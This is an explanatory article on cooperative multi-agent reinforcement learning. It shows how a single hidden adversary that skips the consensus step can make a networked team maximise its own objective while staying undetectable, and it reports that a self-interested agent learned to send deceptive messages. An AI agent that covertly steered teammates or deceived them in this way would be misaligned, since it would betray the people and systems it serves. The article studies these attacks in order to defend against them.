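# Cooperative teams with a hidden adversary, and how a team's learned behaviour departs from its stated goal

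## What is a team's objective, and what does a hidden adversary change?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers have proposed it for sensor networks, teams of robots, traffic control and power grids, where often no single machine sees or controls everything. In many of these applications, the agents form a team with a common goal, usually to maximize the average of their rewards, and share information to pursue it.

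A hidden adversary is a member of a cooperative team that pursues a different goal while the others act as if everyone shared theirs. An attacker may control it, but it may equally be a broken machine, or one whose owner programmed it to prioritise its own results. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proved that under a widely studied learning method a single adversary can lead the whole team to maximise the adversary's goal instead of the team's. Stating that result exactly requires a definition of the team's objective, and researchers have defined it in more than one way.

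### Learning agents and their rewards

At each step an agent observes the state, a description of everything in the environment that affects what happens next. It chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This setup is a Markov decision process.

In a simulation by Figura and colleagues, for example, five agents move on a six-by-six grid. The state consists of all five agents' positions, so there are about 60 million possible states. Each agent can step left, right, up or down, or stay still. Each also has its own target cell. Its reward is the negative of its distance from that cell, minus one for every neighbouring agent it collides with, so the best possible reward is zero.

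Agents receive rewards over many steps and usually give later ones less weight. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. It learns by changing the policy to increase its expected return.

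An actor-critic learner divides this work between two parts. The actor holds the policy and chooses the actions. The critic holds an estimate $V(s)$ of the return that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. After each step the learner compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the new state. Suppose the critic values the old state at 10 and the new state at 12, and the reward is 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\delta$ is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8, which means the step went better than the critic predicted. The critic then raises its estimate for the old state, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action there. A negative $\delta$ has the opposite effect. Nothing in this procedure refers to the designers' goal. The reward and the value estimates determine which actions the actor learns to repeat,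 so an adversary that can alter those numbers can change what the actor learns.

*Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cooperative, competitive and mixed settings according to the objectives of the agents learning in a shared environment. In a cooperative setting, all the agents try to maximise the same quantity. In a competitive setting, each pursues its own success, typically at the others' expense, as chess players do. In a mixed setting, the agents' interests coincide on some outcomes and conflict on others. For example, two drivers approaching a narrow bridge both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to cross first. A team with a hidden adversary looks cooperative to most of its members but is usually mixed.

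### A network of agents with private rewards

How an agent can tell whether its team is doing well depends on who sees the rewards. If every agent receives the same reward, each can learn how the team is likely to do from its own experience. If a central controller collects all the rewards and chooses all the actions, the team can be treated as one agent, and single-agent methods apply. In *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied teams whose agents receive different rewards and have no central controller. They pointed out that sensor networks and road systems often lack a controller, and that one would be expensive to install and would have to exchange messages with every agent constantly.

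Their model is the networked Markov decision process, and Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta took it over with one change. Zhang and colleagues had scored policies by the long-run average reward per step, and the later authors scored them by discounted return. The model consists of

- $N$ agents, each with its own set of actions;
- a set of states, and the probabilities of moving between them given the joint action, that is, what all the agents do at that step;
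- a reward function $r^i$ for each agent $i$, which may differ from everyone else's;
- a discount factor $\gamma$;
- a communication graph, which records who can send messages to whom.

Every agent observes the full state and the joint action. Each agent observes only its own reward.

That last condition creates the difficulty, because an agent on the grid can see where its four teammates moved but not the rewards they received. Zhang and colleagues proved that each agent can raise the team's average return by adjusting only its own policy, if it has an unbiased estimate of how good the joint action was for the team. The estimate depends on every agent's rewards, so no agent can form it alone.

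Their remedy is for the agents to exchange estimates while keeping their rewards private. In the version that Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta analysed, each agent keeps two running estimates, one of the team-average reward and one of the team's value $V$. It adjusts both using its own latest reward and sends the results to its neighbours. In the consensus step, the agent then replaces each estimate with a weighted average of its neighbours' estimates and its own. This can work because the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest total squared distance from them. If three agents with rewards of 5, 5 and 2 each adjust a common estimate to reduce its squared distance from their own reward, and their adjustments have equal weight, the estimate settles at the team average, 4, without any agent disclosing its reward.

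The adversary can also use this exchange to influence the team. If all members received the same reward, they would not need to rely on one another's reports of how the team was doing.

*A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the 2018 algorithm step by step. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) applies the idea to a different learning method, in which each agent trains its critic on its own reward and incurs a penalty for disagreeing with its neighbours.

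### The team's objective and the adversary's

Figura and colleagues gave the cooperative agents the following objective, where $\theta$ stands for the policy settings of all the agents together:

$$J^{+}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{i}_{t+1} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The inner sum averages the rewards of all $N$ members at one step. The outer sum adds up these averages over time with discounting, and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ takes the expected value over everything that chance decides, starting from state $s$. This is the team-average objective. The adversary, agent $j$, has an objective of the same shape with the average left out:

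$$J^{-}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r^{j}_{t+1} \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The cooperative agents do not know that agent $j$ is maximising $J^-$, and their algorithm does not account for the possibility. They also cannot check directly, because rewards are private and an estimate that reflects only one member's interests has the same form as any other.

The adversary may also replace the reward the environment supplies with a different number before passing it to its learning algorithm. $J^-$ is then based on the substituted rewards. The convergence proof requires only that rewards stay within fixed bounds, so $J^-$ can represent many goals, from reaching a particular cell to keeping the other agents away from theirs.

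### Malicious, selfish and broken members

Neither formula contains a term for intent. For example, a robot may have a distance sensor that wrongly reads zero beside one wall. It collects a high reward whenever it stands there, so it maximises a return that its designers did not intend, even though nobody attacked it. A selfish agent also fits the formulas. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a self-interested agent as one that maximises its own reward and disregards the rewards of others. They write that such agents "need not be adversarial by design", even when they end up manipulating their teammates.

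The grid simulation supports this, even though its adversary has an ordinary reward. Like its teammates, the adversary loses points for distance from its target and for collisions, but it skips the consensus step. It sends out its estimates and uses none from its teammates, so its estimates come to reflect only its own reward. A robot running the normal team algorithm with a working transmitter and a dead receiver would make the same updates. The skipped step matters more than an odd reward, because the robot with the bad sensor would contribute only about $1/N$ of the team's shared estimates if it kept averaging like the others.

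In the broad sense, an adversary is any member that maximises an objective other than the team's, whether or not it intends harm. Narrower terms describe what such a member does. In their experiments on defences, Figura, Lin and colleagues tested a greedy agent, which behaves like the adversary on the grid; a faulty agent, which sends the same constant values at every step and never updates its estimates; and a strategic agent, which has full knowledge of the problem and tries to lower the cooperative agents' return as well as raise its own. Researchers studied faulty members before hostile learners. In *When are Distributed Algorithms Robust?*, Gupta, Langbort and Murray (2006) asked whether a team still completes its task when some agents fail to communicate or act correctly.

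The broadest category is the Byzantine agent, a notion from distributed computing. Figura, Lin and colleagues define it as an agent that may follow any policy and send arbitrary information, different for each neighbour. Defences that work against Byzantine agents therefore cover every case above, without assuming anything about the adversary's goal. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, distinguished Byzantine nodes from malicious ones, which break the update rule but send the same value to all their neighbours. The distinction follows from the hardware, since a radio broadcast reaches every listener alike, whereas separate cables allow a sender to send each neighbour a different value. Malicious nodes in this sense are a special case of Byzantine nodes. The adversary of Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta sends the same set of values to everybody,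 so it is malicious by this definition, even if a broken receiver is the only cause of its behaviour.

Readers have to check how each paper uses its terms. *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) uses "faulty" for both malicious and Byzantine agents, including agents that collude to steer the team. *A "Safe Kernel" Approach for Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus* (2019) groups members under an attacker's control with members that merely do not take part in the update.

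### Whose rewards belong in the average

The two 2021 papers define the team's goal differently. In the first, $J^+$ averages over all $N$ members, and the adversary's reward is one of the $N$, tampered with or not. Figura, Lin and colleagues averaged over the cooperative members only. Writing $N^+$ for the number of cooperative agents, $\mathcal{N}^+$ for the set of them, $J^i$ for the return of agent $i$, $\pi^+$ for the cooperative agents' joint policy and $\pi^-$ for everyone else's, their version is

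$$J^{+}(\pi^{+}, \pi^{-}) = \frac{1}{N^{+}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}^{+}} J^{i}(\pi^{+}, \pi^{-}), \qquad \pi^{+}_{*} = \arg\max_{\pi^{+}} J^{+}(\pi^{+}, \pi^{-})$$

To illustrate the difference, suppose three warehouse robots can settle on one of three plans, and robot 3 is the adversary. The numbers shown are rewards per step. If the robots follow the same plan forever and $\gamma = 0.9$, each return is ten times the reward per step.

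| Plan | Robots 1 and 2, each | Robot 3 | Average over all three | Average over robots 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the main aisle clear | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B: give robot 3 priority | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C: everyone collides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With true rewards, both averages favour plan A. If robot 3 records a reward of 10 for plan B instead of the 5 the environment supplied, plan B's average over all three robots rises to 14/3, about 4.7, and overtakes plan A's. By the first definition, a team that adopts plan B has done well, although robots 1 and 2 earn less than half of what they could. The average over robots 1 and 2 remains 5 for plan A and 2 for plan B, whatever robot 3 records.

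The second definition is the better measure for a team under attack, since the adversary cannot change it by editing its own scores. However, the cooperative agents cannot compute the average they are supposed to maximise, because they do not know which members are cooperative, or even how many. They can at best approximate it, though an outside analyst who knows the membership can use it to judge the result.

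The later paper also changes which policies are optimised. In the first version, the maximum runs over $\theta$, the policies of all $N$ members, so the ideal outcome assumes that the adversary cooperates. Figura, Lin and colleagues asked only for the cooperative agents' best policy given what the adversary does. Suppose that robot 3 parks in the main aisle, making plan A impossible, and robots 1 and 2 can earn at most 3 each while it stands there. By this standard, a team that earns 3 has fully succeeded. The standard thus separates the damage an adversary does by misleading its teammates through messages from the damage it does by obstructing them through actions. A good learning algorithm may undo the effects of misleading messages, but obstruction lowers the best result available to any algorithm. When an experiment reports that a defence restored "near-optimal" behaviour, a reader needs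 to know which optimum was used.

### Why the adversary is seldom the team's exact opposite

A hidden adversary need not be the team's exact opponent, for whom every loss to the team is an equal gain ($J^- = -J^+$). In the warehouse example, an exact opponent would rank the plans by the negative of the team average, so it would prefer plan C, the collision. Robot 3 ranks plan C last, as its teammates do, and disagrees with them only about A and B.

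Under the first definition some algebra settles how special strict opposition is. $J^+$ contains the adversary's own return at weight $1/N$. If $S$ is the sum of the cooperative members' returns, then

$$J^{+} = \frac{J^{-} + S}{N}$$

and $J^- = -J^+$ requires $S = -(N+1)\,J^-$ for every policy the team might adopt. With five members, the four cooperative agents' combined return would always have to be exactly minus six times the adversary's. The grid simulation cannot satisfy this. All rewards there are zero or negative, so $S$ and $J^-$ can never have opposite signs. The adversary and its teammates all lose by colliding, and the adversary has nothing to gain from a teammate's distance from its target as such.

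Figura, Lin and colleagues say only that the adversary's objective "may, in general, not be aligned" with the team's. Their definition permits strict opposition, but private rewards make this hard to pursue, because an agent must know its teammates' rewards to minimise them. The strategic agent in their experiments is assumed to know these rewards. It trains its misleading estimates on the negative of its teammates' average reward, but it also seeks a return of its own.

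A team facing an exact opponent can prepare for the worst case, knowing that the opponent will aim for it. A member with mixed interests may help on tasks where its interests match the team's and distort tasks where they differ. Its record on the first kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will act on the second.

### Stated objective, training signal and revealed objective

Much confusion about a team's objective arises because the word can mean three things. The stated objective is the goal the designers wrote down or the agents were told to pursue. The training signal is the reward, or the estimate of reward, that the learning algorithm increases. The revealed objective is a goal for which the observed behaviour would be a good choice.

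The stated objective, the training signal and the revealed objective can all differ. Suppose a courier company's handbook tells drivers to deliver parcels promptly, which is the stated objective. The company pays bonuses for the number of parcels a driver scans as delivered each hour, which is the training signal. One driver joins in summer, when most parcels go to a new housing estate, and learns to start every round there. By December most parcels go to the town centre, but the driver still starts at the estate. This serves both the stated objective and the training signal badly, but it fits the aim of clearing the estate first, which is the revealed objective.

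Anyone can look up the handbook and the bonus scheme, but the revealed objective has to be inferred. Other goals, such as avoiding town-centre traffic, would explain the same round equally well, and there is a research literature on how to choose among such explanations. A revealed objective describes the goal that the behaviour serves, whether or not the driver has that goal in mind.

In the networked team the stated objective is $J^+$. The training signal is less obvious. A cooperative agent cannot observe the team's average reward, so its actor works with the estimate $\bar r$ that the agents have built up by exchanging messages, and the quantity that steers its policy is

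$$\Delta^i = \bar r(s, a; \lambda^i) + \gamma V(s'; v^i) - V(s; v^i)$$

where $\lambda^i$ and $v^i$ are agent $i$'s current settings for the two estimates. This is the earlier formula for $\delta$ with the estimated team reward in place of the agent's own. While every member averages as agreed, $\bar r$ stays close to the true team average, as far as the chosen form of estimate allows, and the stated objective and the training signal roughly coincide. A member that sends estimates and accepts none can pull $\bar r$ and $V$ towards its own reward. The cooperative agents go on increasing their training signal exactly as designed, and the policies that they settle on serve $J^-$.

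## How can one agent make the whole team maximise its objective?

We can see how a single member takes over the team's training signal by following one step of Zhang and colleagues' consensus actor-critic algorithm, in the version that Figura and colleagues attacked.

### One step of the algorithm

Each agent $i$ stores three sets of adjustable numbers, or parameters: $\lambda^i$ for the reward estimate $\bar r$, $v^i$ for the value estimate $V$ and $\theta^i$ for its policy. At every step the agent does the following:

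1. It observes the new state $s'$, the joint action $a$ and its own reward $r^i$.
2. It moves its estimate of the team reward a little towards its own reward: $\tilde\lambda^i = \lambda^i + \alpha_v\,(r^i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\lambda \bar r$.
3. It updates its critic in the same way, using its own reward: $\tilde v^i = v^i + \alpha_v\,\delta^i\,\nabla_v V(s)$, where $\delta^i = r^i + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.
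4. It updates its policy using the estimated team reward: $\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \alpha_\theta\,\Delta^i\,\psi^i$, where $\Delta^i = \bar r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$.
5. It sends $\tilde\lambda^i$ and $\tilde v^i$ to its neighbours and takes its next action.
6. In the consensus step, it replaces both sets of estimates with weighted averages: $\lambda^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde\lambda^j$ and $v^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\,\tilde v^j$.

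The learning rates $\alpha_v$ and $\alpha_\theta$ control how far one step's evidence moves the parameters. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the estimate fastest, and $\psi^i$ gives the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$'s estimate a weight of $c(i,j)$, and each agent's weights sum to 1.

The warehouse robots show why the algorithm uses two error signals, $\delta^i$ and $\Delta^i$. Plan A gave them rewards of 5, 5 and 2 per step, an average of 4. Suppose they have followed plan A long enough to agree that the team reward is 4 and, with $\gamma = 0.9$, that the value is 40. For robots 1 and 2, $\delta$ is 5 + 36 − 40 = 1, so each raises its value estimate. For robot 3 it is 2 + 36 − 40 = −2, so that robot lowers its estimate by twice as much. When the robots average their estimates with equal weights, these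 changes cancel and the value stays at 40. The policies depend on $\Delta$, which is 4 + 36 − 40 = 0 for every robot, so no robot changes its behaviour. If robot 3 adjusted its policy by $\delta$ instead, it would learn to abandon plan A, because its own reward there is below average.

The estimates also have to keep up with changing policies. Zhang and colleagues let both learning rates shrink towards zero and made the policy's rate shrink faster. For example, the rates at step $t$ could be $\alpha_v = t^{-0.6}$ for the estimates and $\alpha_\theta = t^{-1}$ for the policy. Eventually the policies change so slowly that the estimates have time to settle for each one. Late in training, an agent's own reward barely moves its estimates, but the consensus weights do not shrink, so the agent still replaces its estimates with an average at every step.

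### What happens when one agent skips the average

In the attack that Figura and colleagues analysed, the adversary carries out steps 1 to 5 and omits step 6. It leaves $\tilde\lambda^j$ and $\tilde v^j$ unchanged, which is equivalent to giving itself a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0. It doesn't need to know its teammates' rewards or send special messages. If it has not altered its own reward, the estimates it sends accurately forecast its own return, and they mislead its teammates only because the teammates treat them as forecasts of the team's return.

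If robot 3 stops averaging, its reward estimate for plan A moves towards 2 and its value estimate towards 20. For plan B, which gives it a reward of 5 per step, they move towards 5 and 50. Robots 1 and 2 keep averaging these numbers into their own estimates.

The first of the paper's two theorems describes where this leads while all the policies stay fixed. Under its assumptions, every agent's estimates converge with probability one to the same parameters $\lambda_\theta$ and $v_\theta$, the unique solutions of

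$$F^{\top} D^{s,a}_{\theta}\,(\hat R^{\,j} - F\lambda_\theta) = 0, \qquad \Phi^{\top} D^{s}_{\theta}\,(\hat R^{\,j}_{\theta} + \gamma P_\theta \Phi v_\theta - \Phi v_\theta) = 0.$$

$\hat R^{\,j}$ lists the adversary's expected reward for each state and joint action, and $\hat R^{\,j}_{\theta}$ lists its expected reward in each state under the current policies. $F$ and $\Phi$ contain the features, which are the numbers the agents use to describe a situation, such as each robot's distance from the aisle. The $D$ matrices contain how often each situation occurs, and $P_\theta$ contains the probabilities of moving between states. The first equation makes $F\lambda_\theta$ the best fit to the adversary's rewards, giving more weight to errors in common situations. The second makes the value of each state match the adversary's reward there plus the discounted value of the next state, as closely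 as the features allow. Zhang and colleagues had proved a corresponding result for honest teams, with the team-average reward in place of the adversary's.

Figura and colleagues prove the theorem by looking at the adversary first. Once they have established that nobody's estimates grow without limit, they note that the adversary's updates contain nothing from its teammates. It is an ordinary single-agent learner, and for linear estimates such a learner is known to converge. In the long run its parameters $z$ follow the differential equation

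$$\dot z = \bar A z + \bar b^{\,j},$$

where $\bar b^{\,j}$ depends only on the adversary's rewards. All the eigenvalues of $\bar A$ have negative real parts, so $z$ approaches a single resting point from any start.

They then consider the disagreement between the agents. Averaging removes a share of it at every step. The agents' different rewards add to it, but the amount they add is proportional to $\alpha_v$ and so shrinks to zero. The disagreement therefore shrinks to zero too. Since the adversary's estimates approach their resting point whatever the other agents do, everyone's estimates approach that point.

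The second theorem covers the case where the policies change. Every agent now calculates $\Delta$ from the adversary's estimates, so the cooperative agents adjust their policies to raise $J^-$, whereas in an honest team they would raise $J^+$. Each agent's policy converges to a stable resting point of the update in step 4, and Figura and colleagues conclude that the team's policies locally maximise the adversary's objective.

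"Locally" means that no small change to the policies would improve the result, although a very different set of policies might. The maximum is also approximate, because linear estimates seldom fit the rewards and values exactly. For honest teams, Zhang and colleagues wrote the expected policy update as the true gradient plus one error term for misfit in the reward estimate and another for misfit in the value estimate. When both errors are small, the policies settle close to a local optimum. The adversary has the same limitation, so poor features protect the team somewhat, but they also make the team learn equally poorly when everyone is honest.

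The theorems also require all agents to use the same features, since averaging two agents' third parameters makes no sense if one multiplies a distance and the other a speed. The learning rates must shrink in the way described above, and there must be exactly one adversary. Two adversaries that both refuse to average would generally never agree with each other, so disagreement would persist. In a fully connected team with equal weights, the cooperative agents' estimates would settle halfway between those of the two adversaries. Figura and colleagues chose a narrow attack because one successful attack is enough to show that the algorithm is fragile. They don't estimate how long the attack takes.

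### How the weights decide whose rewards count

An adversary that refuses to average is the extreme case of something that also happens in honest teams. Suppose agent 1 gives equal weight to its own estimate and agent 2's, while agent 2 gives its own estimate 0.9 and agent 1's only 0.1. In matrix form, with one row for each agent's weights,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

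If the agents start with estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and only average, after two rounds agent 1 holds $0.30\,x_1 + 0.70\,x_2$ and agent 2 holds $0.14\,x_1 + 0.86\,x_2$. After four rounds the weights on $x_1$ are about 0.19 and 0.16. Both estimates approach $\tfrac16 x_1 + \tfrac56 x_2$.

These limiting weights form the left eigenvector of $C$ for the eigenvalue 1. This is the list $q$ of non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that satisfies

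$$q^{\top} C = q^{\top}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_j = \sum_i q_i\, c(i,j).$$

Each member of the team, including the agent itself, gives some weight to an agent's estimate. The agent's influence is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the influence of the member who gives it. For agent 1 this gives $q_1 = 0.5\,q_1 + 0.1\,q_2$, so agent 2 has five times agent 1's influence.

The same weights apply to rewards. When the learning rate is small, the agents average a new reward many times before later rewards change the estimates much, and by then agent $i$'s contribution has weight $q_i$. Two honest agents with the matrix above therefore maximise one sixth of the first agent's return plus five sixths of the second's. Suppose one plan gives them rewards of 6 and 0 per step and another gives them 0 and 2. The first plan has the higher average, 3 against 1, but with the unequal weights it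 scores 1 and the second scores about 1.67. The agents therefore choose the second plan, even though neither has misreported anything or pursued a private goal.

In *Finite-Time Error Bounds for Distributed Linear Stochastic Approximation*, Lin, Gupta and Liu (2021) proved that linear estimates converge to such a weighted combination if the influence weights settle over time. They called the combination "uncontrollable" in general, because it depends on the whole pattern of communication and no single agent sets it. Unequal weights arise easily in practice because messages get lost or delayed, some machines transmit with more power than others, and privacy rules may let information flow in only one direction.

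Even a rule that looks fair can produce them. Suppose three agents stand in a line, so that the middle one hears both others and the end ones hear only the middle one, and each agent averages equally over everything it has. The end agents use weights of one half and the middle agent weights of one third. The influences are then 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the middle agent's reward counts half as much again as either of the others. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by requiring that the weights an agent receives from all members, itself included, also sum to 1 on average. One rule that achieves this sets the weight between two neighbours to

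$$c(i,j) = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of agent $i$'s neighbours, and lets each agent keep the remaining weight for itself. In the line, the end agents then give themselves 2/3 and the middle agent 1/3, while the middle agent gives each of the three estimates 1/3. All three influences are equal.

That rule needs two-way links. For one-way links, Lin and colleagues used push-sum, in which each agent also passes along a second number that tracks how much weight has accumulated at each agent. Dividing by this number restores the plain average. Each agent has to know how many others receive its messages. The proof also assumes that information from every agent can eventually reach every other, so it does not cover an agent that takes in no information from the others.

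Under the same assumption, Lin and colleagues' method without push-sum gives every member some positive influence, however small. A member that never averages breaks the assumption. Suppose three agents exchange messages and agents 1 and 2 weight all three estimates equally, while agent 3 ignores the others:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad q = (0,\ 0,\ 1).$$

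Agents 1 and 2 pass a third of their influence to agent 3 in every round and get none back, so their influence shrinks towards zero. If agent 3 instead gave its teammates a combined weight of 0.1, it would still end up with about 77 per cent of the influence, and with a weight of 0.01, about 97 per cent. So a robot with a poor receiver can distort the team's objective almost as badly as one with a dead receiver.

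Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, had used this reasoning for a simpler problem, in which each agent has a private cost function and the group seeks the number that minimises the average cost. They proved that if one agent holds its value constant and the step sizes shrink to zero, every other agent converges to that value. The agent need not be everyone's neighbour, as long as its value can reach them through other agents. Figura and colleagues replaced the constant with estimates that the adversary is still learning, and worked out the effect on the policies.

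### An invented example with two plans

A small example, not taken from the literature, shows how much the team can lose and how the loss depends on the learning rate. Three agents choose between two plans, using the weights in the three-agent matrix above, so agent 3 never averages.

| Plan | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

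To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that at every step each agent sees what it would earn under both plans and updates its two estimates with learning rate $a$. Every agent except agent 3 then averages.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 start with the correct figure for plan A, 2.67, and agent 3 starts with its own reward, 0. Suppose also that the learning rate is so small that one step's reward barely changes the estimates. After one round of averaging, agents 1 and 2 each hold (2.67 + 2.67 + 0)/3 = 1.78. After two rounds they hold 1.19, and after ten about 0.05. Their estimate for plan B rises from 0.33 towards agent 3's figure, 1. If the learning rate shrinks to zero, as the theorems require, all three agents eventually estimate plan A at 0 and plan B at 1. They then choose plan B, and the true average falls from 2.67 to 0.33.

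Raising agents 1 and 2's rewards under plan A from 4 to 4,000 would not change the choice, since their rewards have no weight in the limit. This example shows how policies learned under this attack may be "arbitrarily poor" for the team's objective, as Figura and colleagues put it in their later paper on defences.

A constant learning rate gives a different result, because agents 1 and 2 keep adding their own evidence at a steady rate. Let $x$ be the estimate that they hold once it has stopped changing, $r$ their reward and $r^3$ agent 3's. Each step moves their two estimates towards $r$ and then averages them with $r^3$, so

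$$x = \frac{2\,[(1-a)\,x + a\,r] + r^3}{3}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \frac{2ar + r^3}{1+2a}.$$

This is $8a/(1+2a)$ for plan A and $1/(1+2a)$ for plan B. The agents wrongly prefer plan B only if $8a < 1$, which means $a < 0.125$.

| Learning rate $a$ | Estimate for plan A | Estimate for plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.98 | B |
| 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | A |
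| 1 | 2.67 | 0.33 | A |

When $a = 1$, the agents discard their old estimates at every step and average their latest rewards, so they recover the true figures even though agent 3 ignores them.

The threshold of 0.125 is agent 3's gain of 1 from plan B divided by its teammates' combined loss of 8. The same ratio applies to teams of any size with equal weights and one member that never averages. With a constant rate of 0.01, the adversary can therefore lead the team to adopt plans in which its teammates' combined loss is up to 100 times its own gain. This limit is weak, but the theorems, which use shrinking rates, give no limit.

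A high learning rate is a weak defence in realistic problems. Rewards usually vary by chance, and an agent that changes its estimate a lot after each reward will react too strongly to that variation. Agents also learn only from what they do. Once the team has settled on plan B, it rarely tries plan A, so the agents rarely get new evidence for plan A, but they keep averaging their estimates with agent 3's at every step. The team would then also be misled at learning rates above 0.125.

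Agent 3 could also have steered the team by averaging as agreed but exaggerating its reward. It would then have needed to record more than 8 for plan B, because its teammates' rewards for plan A add up to 8. By skipping the average, it gets the same result with its true reward of 1.

### The grid simulation

Figura and colleagues tested the attack on their six-by-six grid, with agent 1 as the adversary and four cooperative agents. Every agent could send messages to every other, and the cooperative agents weighted all five estimates equally. The policies, critics and reward estimates were neural networks with two hidden layers, whereas the theorems cover only linear estimates. The researchers trained one team with the adversary and one without, each for 200 episodes. Each episode began with the agents in random positions and ended after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the agents reached their targets.

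Without an adversary, all five agents learned nearly optimal policies, and each stands on its target in the final positions the paper shows. In the attacked team, only the adversary reached its target. It quickly learned a nearly optimal policy, while the other four collected much lower rewards than their counterparts in the honest team. Total reward per episode probably differs because agents far from their targets lose more at each step and, since their episodes do not end early, keep losing for longer.

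The estimated team reward converged in both teams, though more slowly in the attacked one. An engineer looking only for stable, matching estimates would have found them in both teams.

The cooperative agents did poorly because the team stopped pursuing most of its goal, not because they learned to oppose their own goals. These four agents affect agent 1's reward only through collisions, so a policy that maximises agent 1's return keeps them out of agent 1's way, but where they stand otherwise makes no difference. An agent in a random cell is on average nearly four steps from a randomly placed target, which is far enough to account for the poor results. The simulation does not show how well the method would work for an adversary that needed its teammates' active help, for example to push a heavy object to the adversary's target.

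### Whether the teammates could notice

In this game, a cooperative agent could detect that something is wrong, although the algorithm includes no check for it. No reward on the grid exceeds zero. When the adversary stands on its target and nobody collides with it, its reward is 0, and the team-reward estimate it spreads should also be close to 0. An agent four steps from its own target receives −4 at that moment, so the team average can be no higher than −0.8, even if all four of its teammates receive 0. An agent that knew rewards cannot exceed zero could work out that the shared estimate was too high, but not which member was responsible.

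The check depends on knowing what rewards a member can have. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that in their setting detection is impossible without this knowledge. Suppose three agents want to agree on a meeting point along a road. Agents 1 and 2 are at kilometre 0, and each has a cost of 1 for every kilometre it travels. Agent 3 wants to meet at kilometre 10. It follows the agreed algorithm, including the averaging, but acts as though it were at kilometre 10 with a cost of 3 per kilometre. The apparent total cost is then lowest at kilometre 10, because moving the meeting point one kilometre towards the other two lowers their combined cost by 2 but raises agent 3's apparent cost by 3. An agent that really was at kilometre 10 with that cost would send exactly the same messages.

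Their theorem extends this to any algorithm that always finds the true optimum when everyone is honest, as long as the private cost functions can be any convex functions with bounded slopes. A single adversary can lead such a team to any outcome it chooses, without being detected, by acting as an honest member with a different cost function would. The team can therefore protect itself only by accepting a suboptimal result in some cases where everyone is honest, or by limiting in advance the cost functions a member may claim to have.

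## Will a self-interested agent learn to mislead its team?

An adversary that only skips the consensus step doesn't have to send anything false, but a more capable agent might learn to. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a cooperative team that communicates, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and let only that agent keep learning. They did not program it to lie, but in all three of their tasks it learned to send false messages and earned more than twice what it earned when it could not send any.

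### A channel that the agents learn to use

In Zhang and colleagues' model, every agent sees the whole state, and the messages carry estimates of reward and value. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agents see only their surroundings and send each other messages about what they see. An agent exploring a grid knows which cells it has visited but not which ones its teammates have, so it relies on their messages to avoid revisiting those cells.

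Each agent has an encoder, a neural network that compresses its observation into a list of numbers. This list is the agent's message. A graph neural network, whose calculations follow the links between agents, then combines the messages:

$$X' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k$$

Each row of $X$ is one agent's message, and $S$ records which agents are close enough to communicate. Multiplying by $S^k$ carries messages across $k$ links, so an agent can learn about places far outside its view. The matrices $H_k$ hold learned weights. A final network turns the result into probabilities for the agent's actions. The cooperative agents share one set of weights throughout, while the self-interested agent has its own.

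The numbers in a message have no meaning set by the designers and acquire one during training, as the encoders and the networks that read the messages adjust to each other.

### How the gradient teaches an agent what to send

The advantage $A^i(s)$ measures how much better agent $i$ did than its critic predicted. In the cooperative phase, agent $i$ contributes the following update to the shared policy settings $\theta$:

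$$g^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\, A^i(s)\right]$$

Here $z$ stands for all the agents' observations, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi^j$ is the direction of change that makes agent $j$'s latest action more likely. When agent $i$ does better than expected, the update therefore reinforces what every member did. Adding the contributions of all the agents gives

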